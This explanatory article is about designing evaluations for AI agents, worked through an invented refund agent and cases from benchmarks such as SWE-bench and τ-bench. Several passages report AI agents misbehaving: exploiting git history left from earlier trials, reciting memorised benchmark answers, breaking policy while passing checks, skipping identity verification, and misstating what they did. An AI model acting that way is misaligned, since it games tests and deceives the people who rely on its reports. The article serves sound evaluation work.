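The team also knows the standard in advance when it is a legal requirement. 8th Light's *Production is the New Prototype*, notes from a 2026 conference, includes an example from the financial company Chime. Its compliance staff used to explain the rules at the start of a project and approve or block the product at the end, and a block sent the developers back to the beginning. Now the compliance staff help write the evals, so developers learn about a compliance problem within hours.

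The remaining dispute is about qualities with no fixed right answer, such as how much the agent should explain or when it should hand a customer to a person. Anthropic says teams can waste weeks on features that seem to work but fail unstated expectations, which a good eval would have revealed early. This assumes people can state their expectations before they see any outputs. Criteria drift suggests they often can't, so Husain and Shankar have the better argument for these qualities.

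For a team that already has a prototype, the recommended first steps are much alike:

| Source | First step | Amount | What the team needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, general guide | Write tasks based on real failures | 20–50 tasks | Results of manual checks, bug reports or support requests |
| Anthropic, research agent | Run queries that represent real use | About 20 queries | A working prototype |
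| OpenAI, guide for businesses | Read outputs and classify the errors | 50–100 outputs | An early version and a domain expert |
| *AI Evals* | Read outputs after every significant change | 20–50 outputs, in about 30 minutes | An early version and a domain expert |

Reading 50 outputs takes an afternoon at most, while writing 50 tasks with working environments and graders can take much longer. A team can sensibly read outputs first and then turn the worst failures into tasks.

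Husain and Shankar report spending 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects, mostly on understanding failures. Computing usually costs less than this staff time. In a tutorial written with the consultancy Fractional, OpenAI says teams typically spend $10 or more per engineer per day on running evals, and considers $100 a day hard to sustain.

### Products that added evals late

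Some skeptics go further than Husain and Shankar. They argue that developers built successful coding agents on intuition and user feedback, so other teams can do without evals too. The history of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, partly supports them. According to Anthropic, the developers first made fast changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. They added evals later, first for narrow matters such as concision and file edits, then for harder ones such as over-engineering (writing more code than a job needs).

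In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Thariq Shihipar recalled that when he introduced a tool that lets the agent ask the user a question, the team had fewer evals and relied heavily on employees using the product themselves (dogfooding). Cat Wu said that the team now ranks user complaints and builds evals for them one by one. For example, users dislike it when the agent finishes two parts of a five-part job and asks whether to continue.

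Claude Code's developers still rely on user feedback as well as evals, but for different purposes. New features go to Anthropic's employees first, and reach the public only if enough employees keep using them. When a new model arrives, the team runs the whole set of evals to check that the model can safely replace the old one, which Wu gave as the main reason for building the set. She also said that even with all these tests, the team is not completely confident that a change to the main prompt is an improvement.

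Claude Code is therefore evidence that a team can build a successful agent before it has many evals, but weaker evidence that other teams should try. *Eval Theatre* (Steve, 2026), an essay by a product blogger, points out that coding agents have unusual advantages, because their builders also use them and running the code is an easy way to find out whether it works. A team that builds a tool for doctors cannot casually try it on patients. For the same reason, advice to use evals may also transfer poorly to other products when it comes from people who build coding agents.

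Anthropic describes two other companies' experience:

- **Descript**, which makes video-editing software, judged its editing agent on whether it avoided breaking things, did what the user asked and did it well. People graded the results at first. Model judges later took over, using criteria from the product team, and people still check them periodically. By 2026, according to Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026), in *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*, Descript was replaying real users' projects and getting results on quality, cost and speed within six hours of a model change.
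- **Bolt**, whose agent builds apps, began its evals after the agent already had many users. In three months, the team built a system that runs the agent, analyzes the code it writes, sends browser agents to try out the finished apps, and uses model judges to check whether it followed instructions.

Bolt's history shows that a product can succeed even if its team starts evals late. It is unclear whether the delay hurt Bolt, because nobody knows how much work the same eval system would have taken a year earlier or how many bad releases it would have prevented. All three products succeeded, and Anthropic chose them as examples in a guide that recommends evals. The comparison includes no teams that failed, with or without evals.

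Raindrop, a company that sells monitoring tools, argues that testing before release is in decline. Heavy testing made sense when companies sold software on CD-ROMs and a bug could take years to fix, but the developers of an online service can fix one in minutes. Raindrop recommends that they release a change and compare its results in live use with a baseline.

That argument depends on how soon the team notices an error and whether it can undo the damage. A spelling mistake by the refund agent does little harm. But if the agent tells a customer it issued a refund when it didn't, she may take weeks to find out, and monitoring that relies on her complaint will take just as long.

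In O'Reilly's *Evals Are NOT All You Need*, Aishwarya Naresh Reganti and Kiriti Badam make a more careful version of the objection, arguing that tests written before launch cover only the behavior that the team anticipated. 8th Light recounts an example from Lyft, which tested a support agent on simulated riders who were polite and patient and wrote detailed messages. The agent then performed poorly with real riders, who were impatient and answered in one or two words. Lyft improved its tests by training a model on real riders' messages to play the riders, and the gap between test results and live results shrank.

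Shankar attributes much of the hostility to bad experiences. In an interview that Steve quotes, she says "people have been burned by evals in the past" and stopped trusting them after doing them badly. Steve complains that many teams now have an eval suite that has never affected a decision. He suggests asking a team to name the last release it held back, or the last prompt it reverted, because of an eval. A team can ask a similar question before building its first eval. If no possible result would change what it does next, it should test something else.

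The share of teams that run evals is uncertain. In LangChain's survey *State of Agent Engineering*, 52.4% of organizations said they ran offline evals, which test agents on prepared cases instead of live traffic. In the same survey, 89% had some way to observe what their agents did, and 62% could inspect individual steps and tool calls. *AI Agent Development Status and Trend Summary* (2025), an unofficial digest of the survey, reports that 1,340 people responded in November and December 2025 and that most were LangChain users, so the share running offline evals among all companies that build agents may well be lower. Still, the gap between 89% and 52.4% suggests that many teams without evals already have the transcripts they need for a first round of error analysis.

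### Choosing the first tests by the cost of each error

After reading 50 transcripts, a team will usually have found more kinds of failure than it has time to test for. OpenAI's tutorial with Fractional shows how to choose among them by estimating what each error costs. In its example, an imaginary company wants to automate the inspection of expense receipts. The receipt images are real, but the costs are made up. The system is a fixed workflow of two model calls. The first extracts the details from a photograph of a receipt, and the second decides whether the accounting team should audit the expense. The same way of choosing tests also works for an agent.

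The developers first built a crude version of the whole system and had experts correct its outputs, which gave them 20 receipts with known right answers. They then wrote down what mistakes cost. The company handles a million receipts a year, of which 5% need an audit. An audit costs $2, and failing to audit a receipt that needed it costs $30 on average. For any type of error, the annual cost is roughly

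N × e × s × c

where *N* is the number of receipts on which the error could occur, *e* is how often it occurs, *s* is the share of those errors that lead to a wrong decision, and *c* is the cost of a wrong decision. With OpenAI's figures, this gives:

| Error | Receipts per year (*N*) | Error rate (*e*) | Share causing a wrong decision (*s*) | Cost of each (*c*) | Annual cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
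| Wrong merchant name | 1,000,000 | 85% | None found | – | $0 |
| Missed a handwritten "X" that calls for an audit | 10,000 | About 50% | About 50% | $30 | $75,000 |
| Needless audit because misread prices don't add up | 950,000 | Up to 20% | 100% | $2 | Up to $380,000 |

The merchant name had the lowest score of any field and would probably have been easy to improve. Most of the errors were differences in capitalization or mismatches like "Shell Gasoline" against "Shell Oil #2144", which the BLEU-based grader counted as failures. None of the errors affected an audit decision, so fixing the lowest score first would have saved nothing, and OpenAI left them alone.

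The ranking is more reliable than the totals. In one count, the system missed one necessary audit and ordered one needless audit among the 20 receipts. OpenAI's formula gives an annual cost of about $443,000 for this result, $63,000 more than the existing human process. Without the missed audit, the estimate would be about $268,000, or $112,000 less than the human process. A single receipt therefore determines whether the project appears to lose or save money. A cheaper model later missed no audits, but OpenAI is rightly cautious about that result and expects the true miss rate to be above zero.

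The developers decided what to fix by tracing the wrong decisions back to their causes. In one case, the system did not recognize a snow broom from an auto-parts store as a travel expense. In the other, it correctly identified some tools as unrelated to travel but did not conclude that the receipt needed an audit. The developers clarified the instructions, added three examples and ran the test again.

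The new prompt fixed both original errors, which had come from the decision step, but the system now got two other decisions wrong because of errors in the extraction step. It missed a handwritten "X" on one receipt, and on another it failed to extract a $0.35 debit fee, so the sums did not add up. The score was unchanged, so someone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the new prompt had no effect.

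OpenAI's example also shows why a team may want a few checks on intermediate steps alongside the end-to-end test. The system misread some prices on a $54.96 Walmart receipt and did not notice that the line items no longer added up to the total. It still made the right decision because the purchase was over the $50 limit and consisted of office supplies, so the end-to-end test passed. On a smaller receipt for gasoline, the same misreading could have led to a needless audit.

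### Errors too rare to find by reading

An estimate based on early outputs leaves out anything that did not happen in them. Suppose the refund agent pays out on another customer's order once in 200 requests. A random sample of 50 transcripts has a 78% chance (0.995⁵⁰) of containing no such payout, and a sample of 100 has a 61% chance. OpenAI therefore recommends adding rare but costly cases, and inventing them if necessary.

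Husain and Shankar worry that teams will focus too much on errors they have only imagined, so they ask developers to provoke an error at least once before building an eval for it. For the refund agent, a colleague could spend an hour trying to get a refund on someone else's order. If the colleague succeeds, the conversation becomes one of the first tasks, and its grader checks that the database contains no such refund. If every attempt fails, the team can spend its time on errors it knows the agent makes.

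## Writing tasks and building the test environment

A transcript in which the refund agent pays out on someone else's order documents one failure. Before a team can test for that failure repeatedly, somebody has to recreate the situation and define the right result precisely enough for a grader to check it. The following procedure comes mostly from Anthropic's guide:

1. Take a real failure, or a check that the developers already do by hand.
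2. Fix the starting state, which means every record, file and date that the agent could read.
3. Write the instructions. If the agent talks to a customer, write down what the customer wants and knows as well.
4. State the success criteria. The agent should be able to work out from its instructions everything that the graders check.
5. Write a reference solution, which is a known working answer, and run the graders on it. If it passes, the task is solvable and the graders accept at least one correct result.
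6. Have two people who know the job judge some results independently. If the task is good, they reach the same verdicts and could pass it themselves.

### The refund task in full

To become a complete task, the refund example needs a more exact policy. An invented one might read:

> Refund a damaged order in full, including shipping, to the card that paid for it. The order must total $100 or less, and the customer must report the damage within 30 days of delivery. Check the customer's postcode before issuing a refund. If an order does not qualify, refuse, give the reason and do not offer compensation.

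The task comes in two versions, one in which the agent should pay and one in which it should refuse. Both share this setup:

- **Date:** the clock in the test environment reads 15 June 2026.
- **Database:** customer CUST001 has two orders, ORD-102 (a cable and a phone case, $35) and ORD-103 (headphones, $80). Another customer has ORD-201, also for $35. The refunds table is empty.
- **Tools:** the agent can look up a customer's purchases, check a postcode against an account and issue a refund.
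- **Customer:** she opens with "Order ORD-102 arrived damaged and I'd like a refund." She knows her customer ID and postcode, and gives each one when the agent asks for it.

| | Refund due | Refund refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery date of ORD-102 | 9 June, 6 days ago | 4 May, 42 days ago |
| Expected change to the database | One refund of $35 for ORD-102 | None |
| Expected order of actions | Successful postcode check before the refund | No refund at any point |
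| Expected final message | Confirms the $35 refund | Refuses and gives the 30-day limit as the reason |
| Reference solution | Ask for the ID and postcode, check the postcode, look up the order, refund $35, confirm | Ask for the ID and postcode, check the postcode, look up the order, refuse and explain |

Several of these details prevent unfair results. If the environment used the real date, the correct answer to the first version would change to a refusal after 9 July. The extra orders give the agent a chance to refund the wrong one. When code compares the final database with the expected one, it should ignore the refund's ID and timestamp, which differ in every trial.

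The refusal needs a check on the message because an agent that crashes at the start also leaves the database unchanged. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the developers of another benchmark, reports that τ-bench once counted empty responses as successes. A developer can guard against this by running the graders on an agent that does nothing, which should fail both versions.

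For the sixth step, the team could show two support workers a few finished trials. In one, the agent might ask for a photograph of the damage before paying. The policy doesn't mention photographs, so one worker may pass the trial and the other may fail it. The team then has to decide who is right and put the answer in the policy, where the agent can read it. If only the grader contains the new rule, the agent can fail without having done anything wrong. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where some tasks required a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests checked for it in one particular place.

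### Testing when the agent should hold back

If a suite contained only the first version of the refund task, an agent that gave everyone a refund would score 100%. Anthropic had the same problem with web search in its Claude.ai assistant. Its developers wanted the model to do extensive research when a question required it, but not to search for things it already knew. Testing only questions that required a search could have produced a model that searched for almost everything. The developers therefore also included questions the model could answer without searching, such as "who founded Apple?", alongside ones that needed a search, such as a question about the weather. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the eval.

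A matched pair like the refund task is a demanding form of balance. Since the customer's opening message is the same in both versions, the agent can tell them apart only by looking up the delivery date. An obviously fraudulent request would also test refusal, but an agent could pass by reacting to the request's tone.

It is best to report separate success rates for requests that deserve a refund and requests that don't. Suppose 95% of real requests deserve one. An agent that always pays would score 95% on a random sample of requests and 50% on a suite with equal numbers of each kind. Separate rates of 100% and 0% are more informative than either average because they show that the agent never refuses a refund.

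### A clean environment for every trial

Each trial needs a fresh copy of the environment. In some internal evals, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history from earlier trials. Git stores earlier versions of a project's files, so a developer who restores the files but keeps the history may leave an earlier solution for the next agent to find.

Data left over from an earlier trial can also lower a score. If one trial refunds ORD-102 and the next starts from the same database, the agent will find an existing refund and may rightly refuse to pay twice. Trials that share a machine can fail together when it runs out of memory, and ten such failures are evidence of one problem with the machine. The reference solution should pass every time, so running it several times in a row, and then several copies at once, is an easy way to find both kinds of fault.

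A test should not move real money, so the refund tool needs a stand-in. *Towards Automating Eval Engineering* (Trivedy, 2026), which introduces a LangChain tool for writing evals, suggests simulating any tool that costs money to call or writes to live systems. Recordings of real runs show the arguments each tool receives and the results and errors it returns. If the real payment system rejects a second refund on the same order, for example, the stand-in should reject it too.

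Careless mock tool results make evals hard to interpret. *Building an internal agent*, a blog series by an engineer at Imprint, describes a setup in which every tool has a real version and a mock version, and the evals run on every proposed code change. The engineer trusts the result when every test passes or every test fails, but most runs fall in between. He blames much of this on vague eval prompts and sloppy mock results, along with the agent's own variability, and doesn't yet let the evals block a change.

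### Simulated customers

The refund agent also needs a customer to talk to. A second language model usually plays this role, as in τ-bench, following private instructions about what the customer wants and knows. This is inexpensive and repeatable, but it adds another source of error to every trial.

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks, with seven different models playing the customer. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on which model played the customer. If a team switches its customer simulator between two versions of an agent, it can easily mistake the effect of the switch for an improvement in the agent.

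A model judge also checked whether each simulated customer had followed its instructions, and in 24.4% of the successful runs the customer had not. The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, despite an explicit instruction to wait. For example, one customer began with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." If the customer in the refund task volunteered her postcode, the trial would no longer test whether the agent remembers to ask for it.

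Early disclosure is hard to detect from success rates, because it changed the agent's pass rate by only about 4 points on average and sometimes raised it. In successful runs, however, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer disclosed too much. Customers abandoned the goal much less often, in 134 cases against 480 of early disclosure. But abandonment lowered the pass rate by about 52 points, since even a competent agent fails if the customer leaves before it can issue the refund.

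These counts depend on one model, Claude Opus 4.8, which both wrote the criteria and applied them. In the telecom tasks, Jain and Sandhu could also check mechanically whether the customer had carried out the required actions on a simulated phone. They found 54 runs with a missing action, and the judge had passed the customer on every criterion in 23 of them. The true rate of faulty customers may therefore be higher than they report.

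A simulator can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Most general-purpose simulators gave it a higher rate, up to 77.8%. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns and were polite in about 15%, while GPT-4o wrote short messages in 1% and was polite in 49%. (The people were also playing a role, and nobody owed them a refund, so real customers may be harder still.)

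Simulated customers can make an agent look worse as well as better. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six success rates with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%. The agent's average with the simulator was therefore 50%, close to the 45.2% it achieved with participants from the United States. But on the tasks it had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and on those where its simulated success rate was 60%, it succeeded only 39% of the time.

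Part of the first gap is probably a selection effect, because an agent that fails a task in five simulated runs in a row may still succeed at it occasionally. Selection doesn't explain the second gap, but that gap is based on only three tasks. Seshadri and colleagues also found a success rate of 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that a team testing with one simulated customer would miss.

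Better prompting may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt using what they had learned about real people. Some of the simulator's behavior became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend running most tests with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set that covers easy and hard tasks in every domain, and checking whether the main conclusions still hold.

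A more expensive model doesn't necessarily simulate customers better. In Jain and Sandhu's comparison, Sonnet 4.6 cost about 18 cents per conversation and followed all its instructions 78% of the time, while the open model Gemma-31B cost under 2 cents and did so 85% of the time. A team should use the same simulator model for all the versions of an agent it compares. It should also discard and rerun any trial that the simulated customer spoiled, even if the agent passed.

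### Tasks that fail a capable agent

Even experts who try to write fair tasks often fail. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The agent receives a bug description and the unrepaired code, and hidden tests check its fix. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each problem for fairness.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second look at 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the benchmark. In one, the hidden tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which did not appear in the description, so an agent could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it had chosen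 a different name. In another, the tests covered three bugs although the description mentioned only one.

The best score at the time was 80.9%. If no model could solve the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, so there was little room left for improvement. Some models could pass faulty problems because they had seen the answers in training. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could recite details of some problems or their solutions. For both reasons, it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

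That recommendation did not last the year. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and picked out 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways:

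- AI agents investigated each task with access to the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This pipeline flagged 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed a judgment before seeing the automated analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI puts the true share at about 30% and has withdrawn its recommendation. It sorts the faults into four kinds, each of which could just as easily occur in the refund task:

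| Fault | In a programming task | In the refund task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overly strict tests | The tests require a detail of the code that the instructions never mention | The grader requires the refund note to read exactly "damaged item" |
| Underspecified instructions | The tests check a requirement that an agent could not reasonably infer | The grader expects a follow-up email, but the policy doesn't mention one |
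| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the feature | The grader checks that a refund exists, but not its amount |
| Misleading instructions | The instructions contradict the tests | The policy allows 30 days and the grader applies a limit of 14 |

Unlike the other faults, low-coverage tests let bad work through. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline, so the AI reviewers were weakest at noticing overly lenient tests.

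OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming the benchmark for its models' failures, but outsiders can easily verify that a test imports an unmentioned function. The best score, 80.3%, also casts doubt on the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score 70%, so the best score must include passes on broken tasks. The 30% estimate may be too low, since the engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the first filter had cleared.

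Programmers wrote many of the strict tests to check one particular fix, and the benchmark's creators later used them to judge every possible fix. A team that turns old support tickets into tasks can easily make the same mistake. If the employee who handled the original complaint added a $5 voucher as a kindness, a test that requires an identical final database would fail every agent that followed the policy.

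### When the score changes but the model does not

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from its code and data. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it and later 95%. Anthropic's guide gives several causes for the difference, the first being that graders rejected "96.12" because the correct answer was listed as "96.124991…". A reader could easily conclude that grading errors explained most of the difference.

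*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* breaks down a rise in the benchmark score from 42% to 95%. About two thirds of the gain came from replacing the benchmark developers' own agent harness with Claude Code, which raised the score to 78%. The rest came from correcting the grades of eight tasks and removing a ninth, which depended on a dataset no longer online.

The rounding fault came from a sensible grading method. The developers ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within the range those runs predicted. When all three runs gave the same number, the range shrank to a single value, and a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Hardly anyone noticed while the best agents scored around 20%. As agents improved, they also began to find correct methods the developers had not expected, and the graders rejected some of those. A team should therefore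 recheck its remaining failures whenever it adopts a much stronger model.

The effect of the harness also depends on the model. On the official *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the older Opus 4.1 scored 51% with the original harness and 42% with Claude Code. These scores are a good reason to follow Anthropic's advice that teams test an agent that works roughly the same way as the one their customers use.

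Some faulty tasks penalize agents for following instructions. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Agents were told to reach a certain score, but the grader passed only those that exceeded it. Models such as Claude stopped at the stated target and failed, while models that ignored the target did better. When it revised its task suite, METR (2026) removed 15 of 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring contained errors.

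### Letting agents draft the tests

Writing tasks with this much care is slow, and several companies now offer tools that have a coding agent do some of the work. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested one of these tools, EvalAgent from Amazon Web Services, in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*. They gave it the code and recorded runs of 20 agents and asked it twice for an eval of each agent, once in general terms and once with specific requirements.

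EvalAgent's evals ran without errors and produced meaningful results on the first attempt in 62.5% of cases with Haiku 4.5 and 65% with Sonnet 4.5. A coding assistant that planned its work first but lacked EvalAgent's written guidance on evaluation succeeded in 30–32.5% of cases. Nine of the 14 failures with Sonnet came from the same missing function, and fixing that error would have raised the success rate to an estimated 87.5%. Newer models will probably make fewer such errors.

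But running without errors is a low standard. One eval from the unguided assistant graded travel plans by searching for 30 action verbs, so it gave "the museum was closed" the same score as a detailed plan for a visit. That eval would still have met the standard if it ran. Zhou, Woo and colleagues had no correct verdicts to compare with, so they asked three experts which evals they preferred. The experts chose EvalAgent's over the unguided assistant's in 79.5% of comparisons, which shows that its evals were better, though not necessarily correct. The experiment also used recorded runs, so it provides little evidence about whether EvalAgent can build an environment that resets correctly.

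Husain (2026), in *Claude’s new auto eval tool*, objects to how these tools select what to test. He tried Anthropic's version on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. Before he had read any of the conversations, it listed several possible failures, recommended the rules for transferring calls, and asked him to pick one. He could not tell whether the recommended failure was real or worth his time. The tool then combined four different checks into a single pass or fail and asked whether he would have scored any case differently, but it did not show him enough to decide.

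He was also impressed that the tool found a better range of problems than similar tools he had seen, and its author promised to make changes. His main objection is still that reading the data should come first. *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) makes the same complaint about eval tools in general.

LangChain's experience with its own tool supports this. Trivedy reports that users accepted far more of the evals when the agent interviewed them first than when it wrote everything in one go, and that the first grader was rarely the final one. An agent can save a team a lot of typing on databases, mock tools and reference solutions, but people who have read the transcripts should still choose the failures and decide what counts as a correct result.

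### Signs of a broken task

If the best current models fail a task in all 100 trials, Anthropic considers the task more likely to be broken than too hard. An agent with even a 3% chance of success would pass at least once in 100 trials about 95% of the time, so an agent that never passes has almost no chance of success. Ten failures in a row are much weaker evidence, because an agent that succeeds one time in five could easily fail that often. Anthropic gives no figures for how often these tasks turn out to be broken, but OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified provides some support for the rule. OpenAI found serious faults in well over half of the problems that o3 often failed, even though o3 had occasionally solved some of them.

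Other signs require fewer trials. Several different agents may fail the same single check after passing all the others, or fail by a rounding error. A weaker model may beat a stronger one because the stronger one followed the instructions more closely.

A developer who suspects a task is faulty should run its reference solution first. If the solution fails, the fault is in the environment or the graders. If it passes, the developer should check whether it relies on anything missing from the instructions, such as a file path or function name. If nothing is missing, a colleague who has never seen the solution can attempt the task with only the agent's instructions and tools. If the colleague passes, the task is probably fair and the agent needs improvement.

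## Grading the result of a run

Code can do most of the grading for the refund task. One script compares the refunds table with the expected one, and another searches the transcript for a successful postcode check before the refund. In the version where the agent should refuse the refund, it must also give the 30-day limit as the reason. The agent can phrase that in more ways than a script can list, so a model judge is better for that check.

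Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, using a model judge where code is too rigid, and using people sparingly, mainly to check the other graders. Code is fast and gives the same verdict every time, but it may reject a good result in a form its author did not expect. A model judge can handle varied wording, but its verdict may change when it grades the same result again. Experts are slow and expensive, and they also disagree. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), two experts who labeled the same web-agent runs agreed on whether the run succeeded in 89.3% of cases. A model judge is unlikely to agree with experts much more often than that.

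OpenAI warns that model judges tend to prefer longer responses, and that the order of two responses can affect which one they prefer. It recommends asking the judge for a pass or fail, or for a choice between two responses, and having it reason before it answers. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each quality and letting each one answer "Unknown" when the transcript doesn't contain enough evidence.

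### Comparing the final state

τ-bench's database check is a good model for the refund agent. One of its retail tasks works like this:

1. The task's author writes the customer's private instructions. Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts.
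2. The author also writes down the only change that the agent should make to the database, which is to return the bottle and refund her credit card. Applying that change to a fresh copy of the database produces the expected final state.
3. The agent and the simulated customer talk until the customer ends the conversation.
4. Code compares the two databases. Any difference fails the trial.
5. Code searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64", the two amounts. If either is missing, the trial fails.

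To make sure each task had only one correct final state, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked every task with a low success rate.

Step 5 is the weaker part, because an agent that told Mei the right amounts but swapped them would pass, and one that rounded $54.04 to $54 would fail.

When an agent works on a website, the grader first has to find the evidence. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. One task is to post on the forum asking whether the user needs a car in New York. The grader finds the latest post, then checks that its address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC". For other tasks, it queries the site's database or calls its programming interface. An agent therefore can't pass a task that requires an order just by reaching a confirmation page.

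Some WebArena tasks only need an answer. Code checks the answer for an exact match or for required words, and a model judge handles answers with many valid forms, such as "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes". A few tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't publish, and the agent passes by saying the task can't be done.

OSWorld applies the same idea to a whole computer. According to Anthropic, OSWorld's scripts inspect files, application settings, databases and screen elements after the agent finishes.

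Checks written in code still make many mistakes. Lù and colleagues had six experts label 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the passes given by the benchmarks' own code, but the code passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. These errors can also change which agent looks better. According to the rates that Xue and colleagues list for each agent, the experts gave GPT-4o a higher success rate on WebArena than Qwen2.5-VL (42.3% to 33.3%), while the code gave it a lower one (25.6% to 29.5%). The same reversal occurred on WorkArena++, a set of office tasks.

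A task on a website can have many valid results that the script's author may not foresee, such as a different listing that also fits the request. A task that changes a refunds table has fewer, so the refund agent's grader should make fewer of these mistakes. ServiceNow has since released WebArena-Verified, which *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes as a version with audited tasks and reference answers.

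### When to grade the path

Anthropic advises against grading the agent's route, although its own refund example requires an identity check.

In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026), Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman recommend testing coding agents for specific actions. In one of their example tests, the agent is asked about the weather and fails if it never calls the web search tool. Another checks whether the agent runs the tests before it declares a job finished. They argue that developers often have no idea why an end-to-end score dropped, whereas a test of one action shows them what broke.

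The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Mullen and Gunderman reserve strict checks for simple tasks with one best solution. For complex tasks, they warn against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls and suggest having a model judge whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely. They want end-to-end tests alongside tests of single actions.

Neither company publishes figures on how often path checks mark good runs as failures. The best evidence against grading the whole path is the live web test by Zheng and colleagues, in which SeeAct rarely followed the recorded path in the tasks it completed. This is a strong reason not to require a complete sequence of steps, but it is little evidence for or against requiring one particular step.

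To decide whether to require a step, a developer can ask whether the shop would object if the agent skipped it but still got the right result. For the refund agent, the shop would object only if the agent skipped the postcode check. The grader can find the refund in the transcript, require an earlier successful postcode check for the same customer, and ignore the order of everything else.

Sometimes the tool can enforce the rule. In τ-bench, the tools reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but they leave the agent to work out how many bags the customer has to pay for. If the refund tool blocked refunds until the postcode check succeeded, a correct final database would also prove that the check took place. Enforcing the rule in the tool would also protect real customers.

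Wasted steps make a run slower and more expensive, but they rarely make its result wrong. LangChain's *How we build evals for Deep Agents* describes a sensible approach, which is to look first for models that complete the tasks reliably and then compare those models on efficiency. In one example, an agent takes six steps to report the time and weather when four would do. It gets full marks for correctness and a separate step ratio of 6/4 = 1.5.

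### Right result, broken rules

*Beyond Task Completion* provides the most detailed evidence on corrupt success, where an agent reaches the right final state by breaking the rules. The study ran three models on τ-bench, with four trials of each task. GPT-5 then read the transcripts along with the policy and the expected result, and judged six things:

- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
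- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether it did what it said it had done
- whether it reported data accurately
- whether it respected the customer's wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

To pass the stricter test, a trial had to pass both the benchmark's own check and all six of these.

| Model | Retail, benchmark's check (%) | Retail, stricter test (%) | Airline, benchmark's check (%) | Airline, stricter test (%) |
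| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 79 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61 | 27 | 48 | 30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68 | 16 | 40 | 9 |

In retail, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on the final state of the database, but it broke the rules more often and scored lower on the stricter test. A shop that checked only the database would have picked Mistral-Large-3.

The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94–95% of the flags. This is good evidence that the flagged runs had real faults. It doesn't show how many faults the judge missed, which matters most for GPT-5, because it judged its own runs.

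"Corrupt" also covers faults of very different severity. In GPT-5's flagged airline runs, 35% of the violations were actions that broke policy, and 30% were false statements about the policy. The stricter test fails a trial for either, which the study lists as a limitation.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) shows why the severity of a violation matters. Its tool, AgentPex, extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a model judge to check transcripts against them. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score on τ²-bench, 48 broke at least one rule. But 449 of the 723 violations in Claude's runs consisted of sending a message and calling a tool at the same time, which the instructions forbid but few customers would notice.

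Another model, o4-mini, never did this and scored highest for following the required workflow, with 80.6 out of 100 to Claude's 59.2. But it was the only model that changed accounts without first verifying the customer's identity, which it did seven times. A team that chose an agent by its average compliance score could easily pick the one most likely to pay a fraudster. The team should decide beforehand which violations fail a trial and just count the others.

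### A loophole in the airline's policy

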